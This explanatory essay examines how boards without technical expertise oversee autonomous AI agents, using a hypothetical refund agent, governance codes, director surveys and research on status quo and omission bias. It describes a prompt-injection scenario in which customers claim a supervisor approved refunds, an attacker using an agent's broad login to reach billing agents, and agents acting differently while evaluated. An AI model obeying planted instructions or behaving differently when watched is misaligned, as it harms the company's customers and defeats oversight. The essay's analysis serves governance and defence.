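# How boards without technical expertise oversee autonomous AI systems, and why they may resist unfamiliar ones

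## What does a governing board do when its organisation deploys an autonomous system?

A board governs an organisation, appoints or supervises its management, and is accountable for what the organisation does. Companies have boards of directors, cities have councils, and hospitals usually have directors or trustees. Recently boards have begun to see proposals for software that not only advises staff but also makes payments, replies to customers and changes records by itself. Few board members could build such software, and many would struggle to inspect it, but they are still accountable for it.

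Governing a company is a different job from managing it. The Cadbury Committee, which wrote Britain's first corporate governance code in 1992, defined corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled" (quoted in White & Case, 2024). Shareholders appoint the directors and the auditors, and the directors govern. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), which governments agreed and then revised in 2023, gives a fuller list of the board's duties. A board guides strategy, oversees budgets and large spending, chooses the chief executive and replaces one who fails, and decides how much risk, and of which kinds, the company will accept. It also ensures that control systems exist and work, which is good practice and, in some jurisdictions, a legal duty.

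Most other decisions belong to management. The chief executive proposes strategy and delivers it. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, advises boards in its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) to keep a formal schedule of the matters they reserve for themselves. Whether a particular AI system reaches the board depends largely on that schedule. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the choice to deploy AI "squarely within directors' purview", as part of strategy. This is persuasive for a plan to replace a whole department but less so for one more tool in a department's budget, so a company may well have several such systems running before anyone puts one on a board agenda. The FRC suggests that directors ask themselves whether they are aware of the emerging technologies their company uses, which implies that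 some may not be.

A non-executive director does not work in the organisation's management and depends largely on management for information. Some countries put executives and non-executives on one board, while others have a separate supervisory board with no executives. The OECD acknowledges that non-executives do not usually have the same access to information as senior managers, and recommends giving them direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. The FRC adds site visits and conversations with staff, and makes the chief executive responsible for seeing that management supplies accurate, timely and clear information. For most decisions, though, non-executives work from a board paper written by managers.

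Company codes apply only partly to other boards. Company directors generally meet in private and answer to shareholders, while city councillors commonly debate in public, with officials' reports open to all, and answer to voters. A mistaken payment too small to matter in a company's accounts might therefore become front-page news if a council made it. Councillors may also hold powers that no company has, such as setting a local tax, and they can seldom drop a service the city must provide by law. Hospital boards vary more. Some answer to a ministry and others to a charity or a private owner, but all of them govern clinicians who also follow the rules of their own professions.

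### Software that acts

A hypothetical company sells household goods online and receives 300,000 refund requests a year. A clerk reads each request, looks up the order and decides, and a supervisor approves any refund above £100. This is the company's established procedure, meaning the way people, older software or both do a task before anyone proposes a new system. The head of customer service proposes that an AI agent take over the work and issue refunds without anyone's approval.

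An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An AI agent is an autonomous system that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and software tools to carry them out. But Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and a manager who uses the word in a board paper could mean anything from a simple script to a program with unrestricted access to a computer.

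The IMDA distinguishes two properties of an agent that are useful for a board to know. Its action-space is the range of things it can do with its tools and logins, and its autonomy is how freely it decides when and how to act. A company can restrict one without restricting the other. A refund agent that judges for itself who deserves money, but can pay no more than £50 and only to the card used for the purchase, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that follows a detailed script but has a login to the whole customer database has little autonomy and a large action-space, and may well be the more dangerous of the two.

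The company could instead buy software that only advises. It might read a request and suggest a refund of £42, which a clerk then approves or rejects, so a bad suggestion loses no money unless the clerk acts on it. The agent pays before anyone reads the file, and may have handled the next few hundred requests the same way by lunchtime. A conventional refund script also pays without a person's approval, but someone wrote its rule and someone else could check it. The agent works out its steps afresh for each case, so nobody has approved them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical. A correct refund is therefore only moderate evidence that the agent will handle the next similar request correctly.

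A board can give an agent less than full freedom. The IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person directs and approves every step; the person and agent work together, with approval needed at significant steps such as any payment; the agent runs alone except at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount; or the agent runs alone and people audit its actions afterwards. The refund proposal is at the fourth level. Moving it to the third, with a supervisor approving refunds over £100 as now, would reduce the risk considerably and the savings perhaps only a little. Such choices make up the oversight arrangements, meaning the reporting lines, limits, monitoring, approvals and powers to stop a system that people set up around it. A board can decide on these arrangements even if it cannot assess the agent's code.

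### The proposal on its way up

The engineers know the most. They ran the agent on 5,000 old requests, in a copy of the company's systems where no real money moved, and it reached the same decision as the clerks in 4,900 of them. Of the 100 disagreements, 90 were trivial, but in the other ten the agent would have paid the wrong person. The engineers also know that the customers were writing to human clerks, so none of them were trying to fool a machine, and that clerks make mistakes too, so agreeing with them doesn't always mean the agent was right.

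Test conditions tend to be left out first, probably because they seem like routine details. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a case that shows why they matter. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices, where the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as its "CEO", the results there were much better. But when the same system moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote about 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Still, the change of users was enough to undo a good result, and the refund agent is about to face the same change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn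 that agents may behave differently while being evaluated.

Risk staff receive the engineers' findings on a form with one box for likelihood and one for impact. Ten wrong payments in 5,000 looks "low" in both. At the company's yearly volume, the same rate means about 600 payments a year to the wrong person. Nobody has lied, but the form has no place for the yearly figure, which would have got a director's attention.

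The form also has a box for the data the agent uses, where the engineers have put "order records". But the agent's login can change customers' addresses and card details too, because the engineers used an existing login rather than wait for a narrower one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and they describe a similar scenario. A company sets an agent to sort customer-support tickets and connects a scheduling tool from another supplier, giving the tool wide access that nobody reviews properly. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and the attacker uses the agent to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A test of refund decisions, however large, would not have revealed that weakness.

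The executives then weigh the agent against their other priorities before Christmas. They see a saving in wages, an accuracy figure and a risk rating of "low", but not the general advice from the five countries' agencies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so nobody discusses whether paying out money is such a task.

In a two-page paper, management tells the board that the agent matched clerks' decisions 98% of the time, that it will save a stated amount each year, and that controls are in place, and recommends approval. Each statement is true, or at least defensible. Directors may read an even shorter version, since *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that some now use AI tools to get through their board papers.

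A longer paper would not necessarily help. The FRC's risk factors for bad decisions include poor papers, but also too little time for debate and a habit of bringing matters to the board for sign-off. For significant decisions, it suggests that the paper describe how managers developed and challenged the proposal, and that the board consider an independent report or appoint a devil's advocate. In the refund case, three more sentences would fix most of the paper's problems: the test used old requests written to human clerks, about one request in 500 ended with money going to the wrong person, and the agent's login can alter customer accounts.

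### The alert on its way up

Suppose the board approves, and in the third month word spreads among customers that the agent will pay a refund if a message claims a supervisor has already agreed to it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI model reads. The company pays 40 false refunds a day, averaging £60 each, and so loses £2,400 a day.

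There may be no alert. The system logs every payment, but agents' logs are bulky, repetitive and loosely structured, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that people have trouble finding the meaningful signals in them. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. These payments look proper because the agent made them under its own login and within its permissions, and forty odd cases are easy to miss among some 820 requests a day.

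If an analyst does spot the pattern, she tells the engineers. They change the agent's instructions, confirm that the known wording no longer works, and close the ticket because they see the problem as a bug they have fixed. They don't consider it their job to check whether a reworded message would succeed or how much money has already been lost, and quite possibly nobody else has that job.

Risk staff look at incidents above a threshold, say £10,000. Unless someone decides that several hundred £60 refunds are one incident, the loss can grow indefinitely without reaching that threshold. The head of customer service, who sits above the risk staff, proposed the agent and has good reason to wait for another week of figures before telling the chief executive. The FRC lists fear of speaking up as a sign of a possible culture problem, and managers' reluctance to involve non-executives as a risk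 factor for poor decisions. If the next board meeting is eight weeks away, a steady loss comes to £134,400 by the time the directors meet, and they may see it as one amber square on a chart of forty risks.

Boards can get information from outside this chain, though the available routes suit some problems better than others. The OECD recommends that internal auditors have direct access to the board, and that an audit or ethics committee offer employees a confidential contact for reporting unethical or illegal conduct. But a clerk who thinks the new agent is too generous with refunds may not see that as misconduct to report. Complaints data, which the FRC recommends as a source of feedback, would not help here either, because customers have little reason to complain about refunds they didn't deserve.

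The FRC puts a more promising question to audit committees, asking whether there are clear triggers for bringing risks to the board quickly. For the refund agent, a suitable trigger might be a week in which total refunds exceed the forecast by a tenth, whatever the size of each payment. The alert could go first to a duty manager with the power to switch the agent off that evening, which would save more money than any report to the board. Whether such a manager exists depends partly on what the directors asked for when they approved the system.

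### What a director may lack

A director who says she lacks technical expertise may mean that she could not build the system. That is true of most directors and most of what their companies use, and it is rarely much of a handicap. An airline's board, for example, can oversee the airline without being able to build an engine. Even people who can build an agent may not know everything it will do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee.

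A director who cannot judge evidence about the system has a more serious problem. Even with the full test report, she could not tell whether 5,000 old requests were a fair sample, or how strongly the agent's agreement with the clerks showed that it was right. She might also take too much comfort from a perfect score. An agent that made no wrong payments in 5,000 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 3 in 5,000, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence range. For this company, that would mean about 180 wrong payments a year, even if future requests resemble the old ones. She mostly lacks statistical skill, along with some knowledge of how people cheat refund systems. A board can get both from outside experts, much as audit committees already rely on outside auditors.

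The remaining gap is not knowing what to ask, and it probably does the most harm, because a board hires an expert only after someone has noticed the need for one. A director who has never heard that an agent's login can give it more access than its task requires will not ask for a list of permissions, and the two-page paper gives her no reason to. Yet this gap looks the easiest to close, because a director can ask the useful questions without knowing how to program. She can ask who wrote the requests in the test, what else the agent's login can do, how much it could pay out before a person noticed, and who can turn it off at night. Judging the answers may still take an outside expert.

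## What do directors know about AI, and do they hold it back or hurry it?

Nobody seems to have tested how many directors would think to ask about an AI agent's login. Researchers have mostly asked directors how much they or their boards know, and many of those researchers work for firms that sell advice to boards.

*Governance of AI*, by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, covers two rounds of one such survey. Between May and July 2024, Deloitte questioned 468 people in 57 countries, and 79% said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. In January and February 2025, it questioned 695 people in 56 countries, and the share fell to 66%. About 15% of respondents in each round were executives. The fall would be too large to be due to chance if the samples were random, but they probably weren't, and Deloitte does not claim to have asked the same people twice.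 The survey also counted every form of AI, including older kinds such as computer vision, so a bank director who understands fraud-detection software could fairly have said that her board had some experience, even if it knew nothing about agents.

The newest large survey is PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September. Roughly 600 directors of US public companies chose up to three skills that their boards needed to strengthen. Of these directors, 71% chose AI, more than twice the share that chose any other skill, according to PwC's summary of the results, *Governing what's next* (2026). But a board that already has some AI skill might still want more, so the 71% is not a measure of how many boards know too little.

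Directors seem more confident about their knowledge of AI when they compare themselves with each other. In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members of companies with revenues of at least $100 million. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026), 75% of the board members rated their knowledge of AI as level with or ahead of their peers'. This is compatible with Deloitte's result, because if most directors know little, a director who knows little can truthfully say that she is keeping pace. But nearly 40% of the chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy.

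All these answers are self-ratings or ratings by colleagues, which can be too high or too low. Directors may overrate their knowledge because they have never heard of problems such as prompt injection, or rate themselves lower after a course because it showed them how much they have to learn. A better survey would give directors a flawed proposal, such as the two-page paper on the refund agent, and record what they asked. It would cost more than a questionnaire, though perhaps not much more.

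Directors can report more reliably on the information they receive. PwC's survey also covered this, and according to Okdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish newspaper report, only 46% of directors rated the information on their company's AI strategy as good or excellent. On measures that link AI's results and risks to business performance, 82% said that what they received was fair or poor, or that they received nothing. This fits the idea that board papers lose their most useful figures as they pass up through the company. The ratings may even be too generous, since a director can rate a paper as good without knowing what its writers left out. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, presented the survey as a warning about wasted investment, but a board without figures on AI's results and risks is also badly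 placed to notice harm.

Boards do not appear to be recruiting directors to fill their gaps in AI expertise. When PwC asked what mattered in the next candidate, 81% of directors called a fit with the board's culture very important, and 27% said the same of specialised expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity. These priorities may be reasonable, because a board has few seats, each director must deal with everything from pensions to takeovers, and a company can hire a specialist for a week. But among directors in the same survey who wanted a colleague replaced, the share citing insufficient expertise rose from 21% to 39% in a year, which means many are unhappy with the expertise their boards have now.

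### How often boards discuss AI

In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, more than 62% of directors said they set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) reports a survey of 772 people that the consulting firm ran a few months later with BoardProspects, a recruitment marketplace for directors. Only 26% said their boards discussed AI at every meeting. Both results can be true because a board that held one long discussion of AI a year would answer yes to NACD's question.

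Other surveys found that even fewer boards discuss AI at every meeting. Deloitte found 17% in early 2025, and the business school IESE found 15% among 130 directors and chief executives in 24 countries, as reported in The Corner's *AI being integrated slowly into board agendas, according to IESE study*. The figures probably differ in large part because of who answered. In Protiviti's sample, 36% were executives without a board seat. Industry also matters. In the same survey, 55% of technology, media and telecommunications organisations had AI on every agenda, against 33% in financial services. Protiviti also acknowledges that some respondents may not have counted discussions in committees.

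It is more worrying that 19% of Protiviti's respondents said their boards discussed AI only when management brought it up. Such a board depends, for example, on the head of customer service to report that his own refund agent is losing money. By comparison, a company with one modest chatbot may not need to discuss AI at every meeting.

### Where the boardroom statistics come from

News reports often quote a few figures on AI experts and AI committees, and Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* collects several of them. It credits the consulting firm McKinsey with a survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, and nearly one in three said AI was not on their agendas. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* attributes these results only to "a global survey of directors". The wording and the 66% match Deloitte's survey,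 in which 31% also said AI was not on the agenda, so the finding is almost certainly Deloitte's. A reader who sees the figure in all three places could easily mistake it for three separate findings.

Axios also reports that only 39% of Fortune 100 companies have any form of board oversight of AI. McKinsey wrote more narrowly that 39% had *disclosed* such oversight as of 2024, and it counted a committee, an expert director or an ethics board. Axios says that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI expertise, but it credits only "another recent report", so readers cannot check what counted as expertise. It also cites NACD's findings that 17% had an AI education plan for directors and 6% had a dedicated AI committee. NACD reserves the full results of its board surveys for members.

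Other counts have produced very different results. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, covers 3,048 US companies in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026). Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* uses ISS data on the S&P 500 alone, as does a paper by ISS-Corporate (2026), the related business that serves companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, published a count in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported another count by the accounting firm EY.

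| What was counted | Companies | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise disclosed among directors | S&P 500, December 2025 | under 3% | The Conference Board |
| At least one director with AI-related expertise | S&P 500, date not given | 13% | Axios, from an unnamed report |
| At least one director with AI skills | 3,048 US companies, 2026 | 16% | ISS |
| At least one non-executive director with AI skills | S&P 500, date not given | 68% | Morgan Stanley, from ISS data |
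| Disclosed board oversight of AI | 3,048 US companies, 2026 | 8% | ISS |
| Disclosed board oversight of AI | S&P 500, data through 2025 | 22% | ISS-Corporate |
| Committee, expert director or ethics board disclosed | Fortune 100, 2024 | 39% | McKinsey |
| AI disclosed as a focus of board oversight | Fortune 100, 2025 | 48% | Cybersecurity Dive, from EY |

Company size explains some of the spread. If 68% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI skills, that is about 340. ISS found 481 such companies in its whole group, which would leave about 140 among the other 2,550, or roughly 6%. The 16% and 68% figures can both be right if ISS used the same definition for each.

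Company size cannot explain why one count finds 68% and another under 3%, since both cover the S&P 500. The counts probably use different definitions of an AI expert. The Conference Board found that 51% of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, and a broad definition could include many of those directors, such as a former software executive who has never worked on a machine-learning system.

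The counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. According to EY, the share of Fortune 100 companies that named AI as a focus of board oversight rose from 16% to 48% in a single year. Some boards surely did start overseeing AI that year. But The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% to 83% between 2023 and 2025, and lawyers who add that risk to a company's filings have good reason to add that the board oversees it. Changes that require more than new wording in a filing have been slower. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021.

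### Do boards press for speed?

Chief executives tend to report that their boards hurry AI, although directors who do not understand it are commonly assumed to resist it. In BCG's survey, about 60% of chief executives agreed that their boards were rushing AI, and more than a third said their boards overestimated what it could replace. One wished that directors would stop watching "fake business news" about what AI can do.

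This is good evidence against the idea that boards generally block AI, but there are reasons to be cautious about the 60%. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and this one was "My board is rushing AI transformation". Chief executives also have a personal stake in the pace. On average, those surveyed thought that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for AI returns, while board members put the share at 27%. An executive who expects to be judged on returns may well call a demanding timetable rushed. Also, 76% of BCG's respondents came from private companies, whose boards often include the owners or their representatives, so the result may not apply to listed companies, let alone city councils.

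BCG also claims that directors with less confidence in their knowledge are more likely to think their organisations are too slow, and it attributes this to a fear of missing out. The chart printed with this claim covers only the directors who called themselves "uncertain" of their knowledge. They were 2% of 274, which is five or six people. Their answers were split 40%, 20% and 40% between calling the pace inconsistent, too slow or right, which is possible with five people but not with six. So at most two directors said their organisation was too slow, and at least as many chose one of the other options.

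Five people are too few to support a claim about directors in general. Even if they were a random sample of all uncertain directors, two out of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%. BCG also prints no matching figures for the other 269 directors, so readers cannot tell whether the uncertain ones differed from the rest. BCG may have had a larger group in mind, since another 23%, or about 63 people, said they were behind some of their peers but learning. The claim could still be true, because a director who doesn't know what can go wrong has less reason to slow down.

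Deloitte's respondents also leaned towards speed. In early 2025, 53% said their organisations needed to accelerate AI adoption, and 25% were satisfied or very satisfied with the pace. The other options were that the organisation had yet to start or that AI was not relevant to it. Respondents could not answer that adoption was going too fast, so the survey could not have revealed a cautious majority.

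Other executives complain that boards are slow. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 US executives run with The Conference Board, 35% said slowness to react to emerging risks and opportunities prevented boards from being more effective, and 34% said their boards were not keeping pace with digital transformation. In financial services the second figure was 50%, though only 68 executives answered. These complaints are compatible with BCG's, because a board can be impatient for savings from AI and still take months to notice what an agent is doing to the company's customers. It also matters who is answering, since 95% of the executives who sat on the board rated it good or excellent, compared with 17% of those who rarely dealt with it.

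Anecdotally, some boards push hard for AI. Korn Ferry's *AI is Here. Is Your Board Ready?* mentions directors at a Fortune 50 healthcare company who said they had pressed for a tenfold increase in AI investment, and board members at a drug company who challenged management to develop 1,000 new uses for AI. But Korn Ferry is a recruitment and consulting firm that advises boards, and it offered these as examples to follow, so it had no reason to look for boards that had sensibly decided against such a push.

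Most of this evidence comes from Deloitte, PwC, BCG and Protiviti, which all sell help with AI or with governing it and gain if boards feel both behind and unprepared. That does not make their numbers false, and some of the results are awkward for their own clients. But the sponsors choose the questions and probably draw many respondents from people who already know them. The method notes from Deloitte and BCG describe who answered but not how many people declined. The sponsors may also influence the answers. PwC advises boards to challenge management on whether the company is moving "bold enough and fast enough", and a director who has heard this from her consultants may be repeating it when she tells a consultant's survey that she wants to go faster.

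### Wanting AI and approving an agent

A director can want more AI and still vote against the refund agent. She might think the company is years behind its competitors but that no program should have a login that can change customers' card details. Or she might approve the agent on condition that a supervisor signs off refunds over £100. Whether that condition counts as resistance is unclear, and a survey about the "pace of AI adoption" can't record it.

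The closest evidence on actual delay comes from executives. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results of an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. IBM sells AI and software for governing it. When deployment runs ahead of their organisation's governance, 56% said they press on within agreed risk limits, and a third said they delay deployment entirely until the governance is ready. But these executives described their general practice, and neither they nor IBM said how often a board had made the decision. Waiting for controls is also different from wanting clerks to keep doing the work permanently.

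Bad experiences with AI do not seem to have made most organisations stop. Eight in ten executives in IBM's survey said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response. An incident could be anything from a data leak to a failed agent, so some may have needed no new policy. Executives in the survey also reported much more governance than companies disclose. 98% said someone at board level had formal responsibility for AI risk, and 26% reported a dedicated board committee. The survey covered different countries from the American counts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

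Directors are more careful about AI in their own work than in the company's. PwC found that 40% of directors reported using it in their oversight role in 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, a survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026, found that nearly half of public companies did not expressly support using AI for board activities. Some of this caution is ordinary prudence about confidential papers. But the findings also suggest that people who favour AI for the company can hesitate to rely on it themselves, which is closer to the question a board faces when considering an autonomous agent.

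Caution also seems to grow with experience. Protiviti asked what stood in the way of getting full value from AI, and 56% of respondents in the most advanced organisations named concerns about managing its risks, compared with 20% in those just starting. We would expect the opposite if worry came mainly from ignorance. Beginners may not have met the problems yet, or may have nothing running that could go wrong. Only 8% of all respondents blamed a lack of engagement by leaders, but most respondents were leaders themselves.

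None of these surveys recorded how many proposals for agents came before boards, or how many the boards approved, restricted or refused. Deloitte, Protiviti and BCG also finished their fieldwork before the agent incidents of summer 2026. Any evidence that boards have become stricter since then is probably in their minutes, which few companies publish.

### Do expert directors improve results?

Recruiters and journalists like to quote a figure from research at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research on boards it calls digitally and AI-savvy. According to Axios, companies with such boards outperform their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity, which is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' money in the company. That gap is very large, and if adding a director or two caused it, almost nothing else a board could do would be worth as much.

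The profits may instead have come first, because a profitable company can attract sought-after directors more easily than a struggling one. Technology companies are also more likely than builders' merchants, for example, to have both AI experts and high returns, so a comparison would need to match companies closely by industry and size. Return on equity can also rise without any improvement in the business. A company that earns £12 million on £100 million of equity has a return of 12%. If it borrows £50 million to buy back its own shares, and the interest costs £2 million after tax, it earns £10 million on £50 million of equity, and its return rises to 20%.

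Consulting firms report similar patterns, which are easy to misread in the same way. In Protiviti's survey, 63% of organisations that saw high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, against 13% of those that saw low returns. But the respondents judged the returns themselves, and a company whose AI is making money has more to discuss. PwC calculated that S&P 500 companies investing more than 0.5% of revenue in AI, excluding AI builders such as Nvidia, beat the median shareholder return in their sectors by 21% between 2022 and 2025. Companies that were already growing had more to spend, though, and their shares might have done well anyway.

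Expert directors may still help, and Korn Ferry's summary of the MIT work suggests how. Boards with a technology committee may spend 40% of their time on the subject, compared with 10–20% when it fell to the audit committee or the general session. An expert might make that time more useful, or might persuade the board to devote more time to technology in the first place. But if most of the benefit comes from the extra time, a company that appoints an expert without changing the agenda will gain less than it hoped. To separate these effects, a researcher could compare companies that gained or lost an expert director for an unrelated reason, such as a death or a move abroad, with similar companies whose boards stayed the same over time.

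Even a perfect study of profits would not show whether expert directors make autonomous systems safer. A large company could send six hundred refunds a year to the wrong people, for example, with little effect on its return on equity. A count of security breaches could also mislead, because a director who knows what to look for may lead the company to find and report more of them. A fairer test would be how long breaches go undiscovered, since an expert who asks the right questions should shorten that time.

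## Why can an established procedure look safer than an unfamiliar system?

A director who asks the right questions about an agent may still want people to keep doing the work, and she may well be right. The established procedure has a long record, and staff have already learned to find and repair many of its failures. The new system has a short record, usually compiled by people who want the board to approve it. A longer record would change some directors' minds but not others'. Psychologists have mostly studied the reluctance that would remain, but the reluctance that a longer record would overcome is more justified than the word "resistance" suggests.

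### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the household-goods company also pays 10,000 supplier invoices a year. Last year its clerks sent money to the wrong account 20 times, a failure rate of 0.2%. Management now proposes an agent that handled 500 invoices in a trial without a failure. An agent with the same failure rate as the clerks could easily have produced that result, though management would probably point out in a board paper that zero is lower than 0.2%. The clerks average one such mistake per 500 invoices, and they would get through about 37% of batches that size without any.

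The board can calculate how high the agent's failure rate might still be. If the agent fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, we rule out a failure rate if it would make the observed clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 500 clean cases, the bound is 0.6%, three times the clerks' rate, so the board cannot yet call the agent safer. It would need about 1,500 clean cases to bring the bound down to 0.2%.

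Even a much safer agent could easily fail that test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the clerks' rate, would have only a 47% chance of passing, so a board that dropped any agent at its first mistake would drop this one more often than not. If the agent made one mistake, the company would need about 2,400 cases in total to support the same claim. The clerks' rate is uncertain too. Twenty failures in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.12% to 0.31%, and they include only the mistakes that somebody found.

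Even 1,500 clean cases can mislead. The 3/n rule holds only for independent cases, and if all the invoices came from 40 regular suppliers, the agent may just have solved 40 easy problems many times over. As with the refund agent, future cases may also differ from those in the trial, since fraudsters who send forged changes of bank details have good reason to study an agent once it pays real money. The agent may also change, and more abruptly than a team of clerks, who seldom all leave at once. If the AI company replaces the underlying model in March, the 1,500 cases will have come from a system that is no longer in use.

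A failure rate also leaves out the size of each failure. A clerk who mistypes an account number misdirects one payment, but an agent that accepts a forged request to change a supplier's bank details might misdirect every payment to that supplier until someone complains. So a director could accept that the agent fails less often and still reasonably prefer the clerks.

She might also prefer to wait, because the board can approve a better-tested agent in six months but can't easily reverse an approval once the clerks have left. Waiting is useful as long as the company gathers evidence in the meantime. It could, for example, run the agent alongside the clerks and compare their decisions, while letting only the clerks make payments. If the board refuses without asking for such a trial, it will know no more in six months than it does now, and the company will have made whatever mistakes the agent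 would have prevented.

### Keeping what is already there

Some people favour an option simply because it is the current one, which psychologists call status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it with a questionnaire answered by 486 students, more than three-quarters of them first-year MBA students. In the neutral version of one problem, the students had inherited a large sum of money and had to choose an investment. In another version, they had inherited a portfolio that already held one of the same investments, and switching would cost almost nothing. The odds and returns were identical, so someone who cared only about those should have chosen the same investment in both versions.

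Pooling the results from all their problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an existing option gets about 18 percentage points plus 83% of the share it would get in a neutral vote. Two options that would split a neutral vote evenly therefore split 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one, and an existing option with only 39% support in a neutral vote would still narrowly win. But by the same formula, a clearly better new option usually wins. If 90% of people would choose the agent in a neutral vote, about 75% would still choose it over clerks who already have the job. So the bias matters most when the choice is close, as it tends to be for a board after a short trial.

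Two of the problems resemble decisions that managers face. In one, the students ran a consulting firm whose new landlord would pay all the costs of moving. Students in the old building would accept a rent increase worth about 10% of the new rent to move to the better one, while students in the better building wanted a 22% cut to move to the old one. In the other, the students helped to manage an airline and leased aircraft in each of two consecutive years, with no cost for switching. When a bad forecast followed a good year, 57% of 28 students chose the large fleet, compared with 43% of 23 students who received the bad forecast first. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are too small for it to be strong evidence by itself.

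Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, publicly registered their plans and then repeated four of the problems with 311 and then 316 American online participants. They found the bias in three of the four. It was strongest when participants divided a public agency's budget between two road-safety programmes, the problem closest to a board's work. It was weak or absent when they chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Changing the colour costs nothing and the result is certain. In the other problems, participants might have imagined hidden costs or unpleasant surprises. If they did, part of what looks like bias is the same caution that the invoice calculation supports.

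Xiao and colleagues also set out a more general defence of the status quo. A procedure that has worked before will probably work again, and an option people chose in the past has presumably passed somebody's inspection. This defence is only as good as that inspection. If nobody has reviewed the clerks' routine in twenty years, its survival shows only that the company can tolerate the routine's failures, not that the routine is safe.

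Real boards might have more status quo bias than the students. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire always named the alternatives, while in ordinary life people may not notice that they have a choice. A board gets a paper and votes when someone proposes introducing an agent, but it doesn't vote on whether to keep the clerks for another year. The board could make the choice more neutral by asking which of the two the company would pick if it were setting up the department today, and then adding the costs of switching separately.

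### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

People commonly judge harm that comes from acting as worse than the same harm from failing to act, a tendency called omission bias. Directors may feel that they have done nothing if clerks pay a thief under the existing procedure, but they have acted if they approved an AI agent that does the same.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but sometimes kills through side effects. The students gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Any number below 10 saves lives overall, so a student who cared only about the number of deaths should have answered 9. Only 9% answered 9 or 10, while 57% answered between 1 and 8. Another 23% would accept no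 vaccine deaths, which means they would rather let ten children die of the disease than have the vaccine kill one.

Some of these students may have objected to compulsion, which would not be omission bias. But Ritov and Baron also asked about a vaccine that would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. This vaccine was just as compulsory, yet 47% now accepted the maximum risk. Many students had objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. An agent raises the same issue, because it may cut the number of suppliers who lose money while harming some whom the clerks would have paid correctly.

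In a further experiment, Ritov and Baron told students that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, but that no available test could identify them. A parent cannot act on this information, so it gives no reason to change the acceptable overall death rate. Still, 12 students accepted a lower rate than before, and only two accepted a higher one. The students' answers did not change significantly when they learned of a similar unidentifiable group susceptible to the disease itself.

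A board paper that reports that the agent struggles with some kind of invoice, and that nobody yet knows which kind, may therefore put directors off more than the risk deserves. Nobody writes a similar sentence about the clerks, who surely have weak spots too. The comparison would be fairer if the paper listed what the company doesn't know about both. The analogy is imperfect because the students knew the overall death rate exactly, while a board rarely knows an agent's overall error rate. A hidden weakness is sometimes a good reason to doubt the overall figure.

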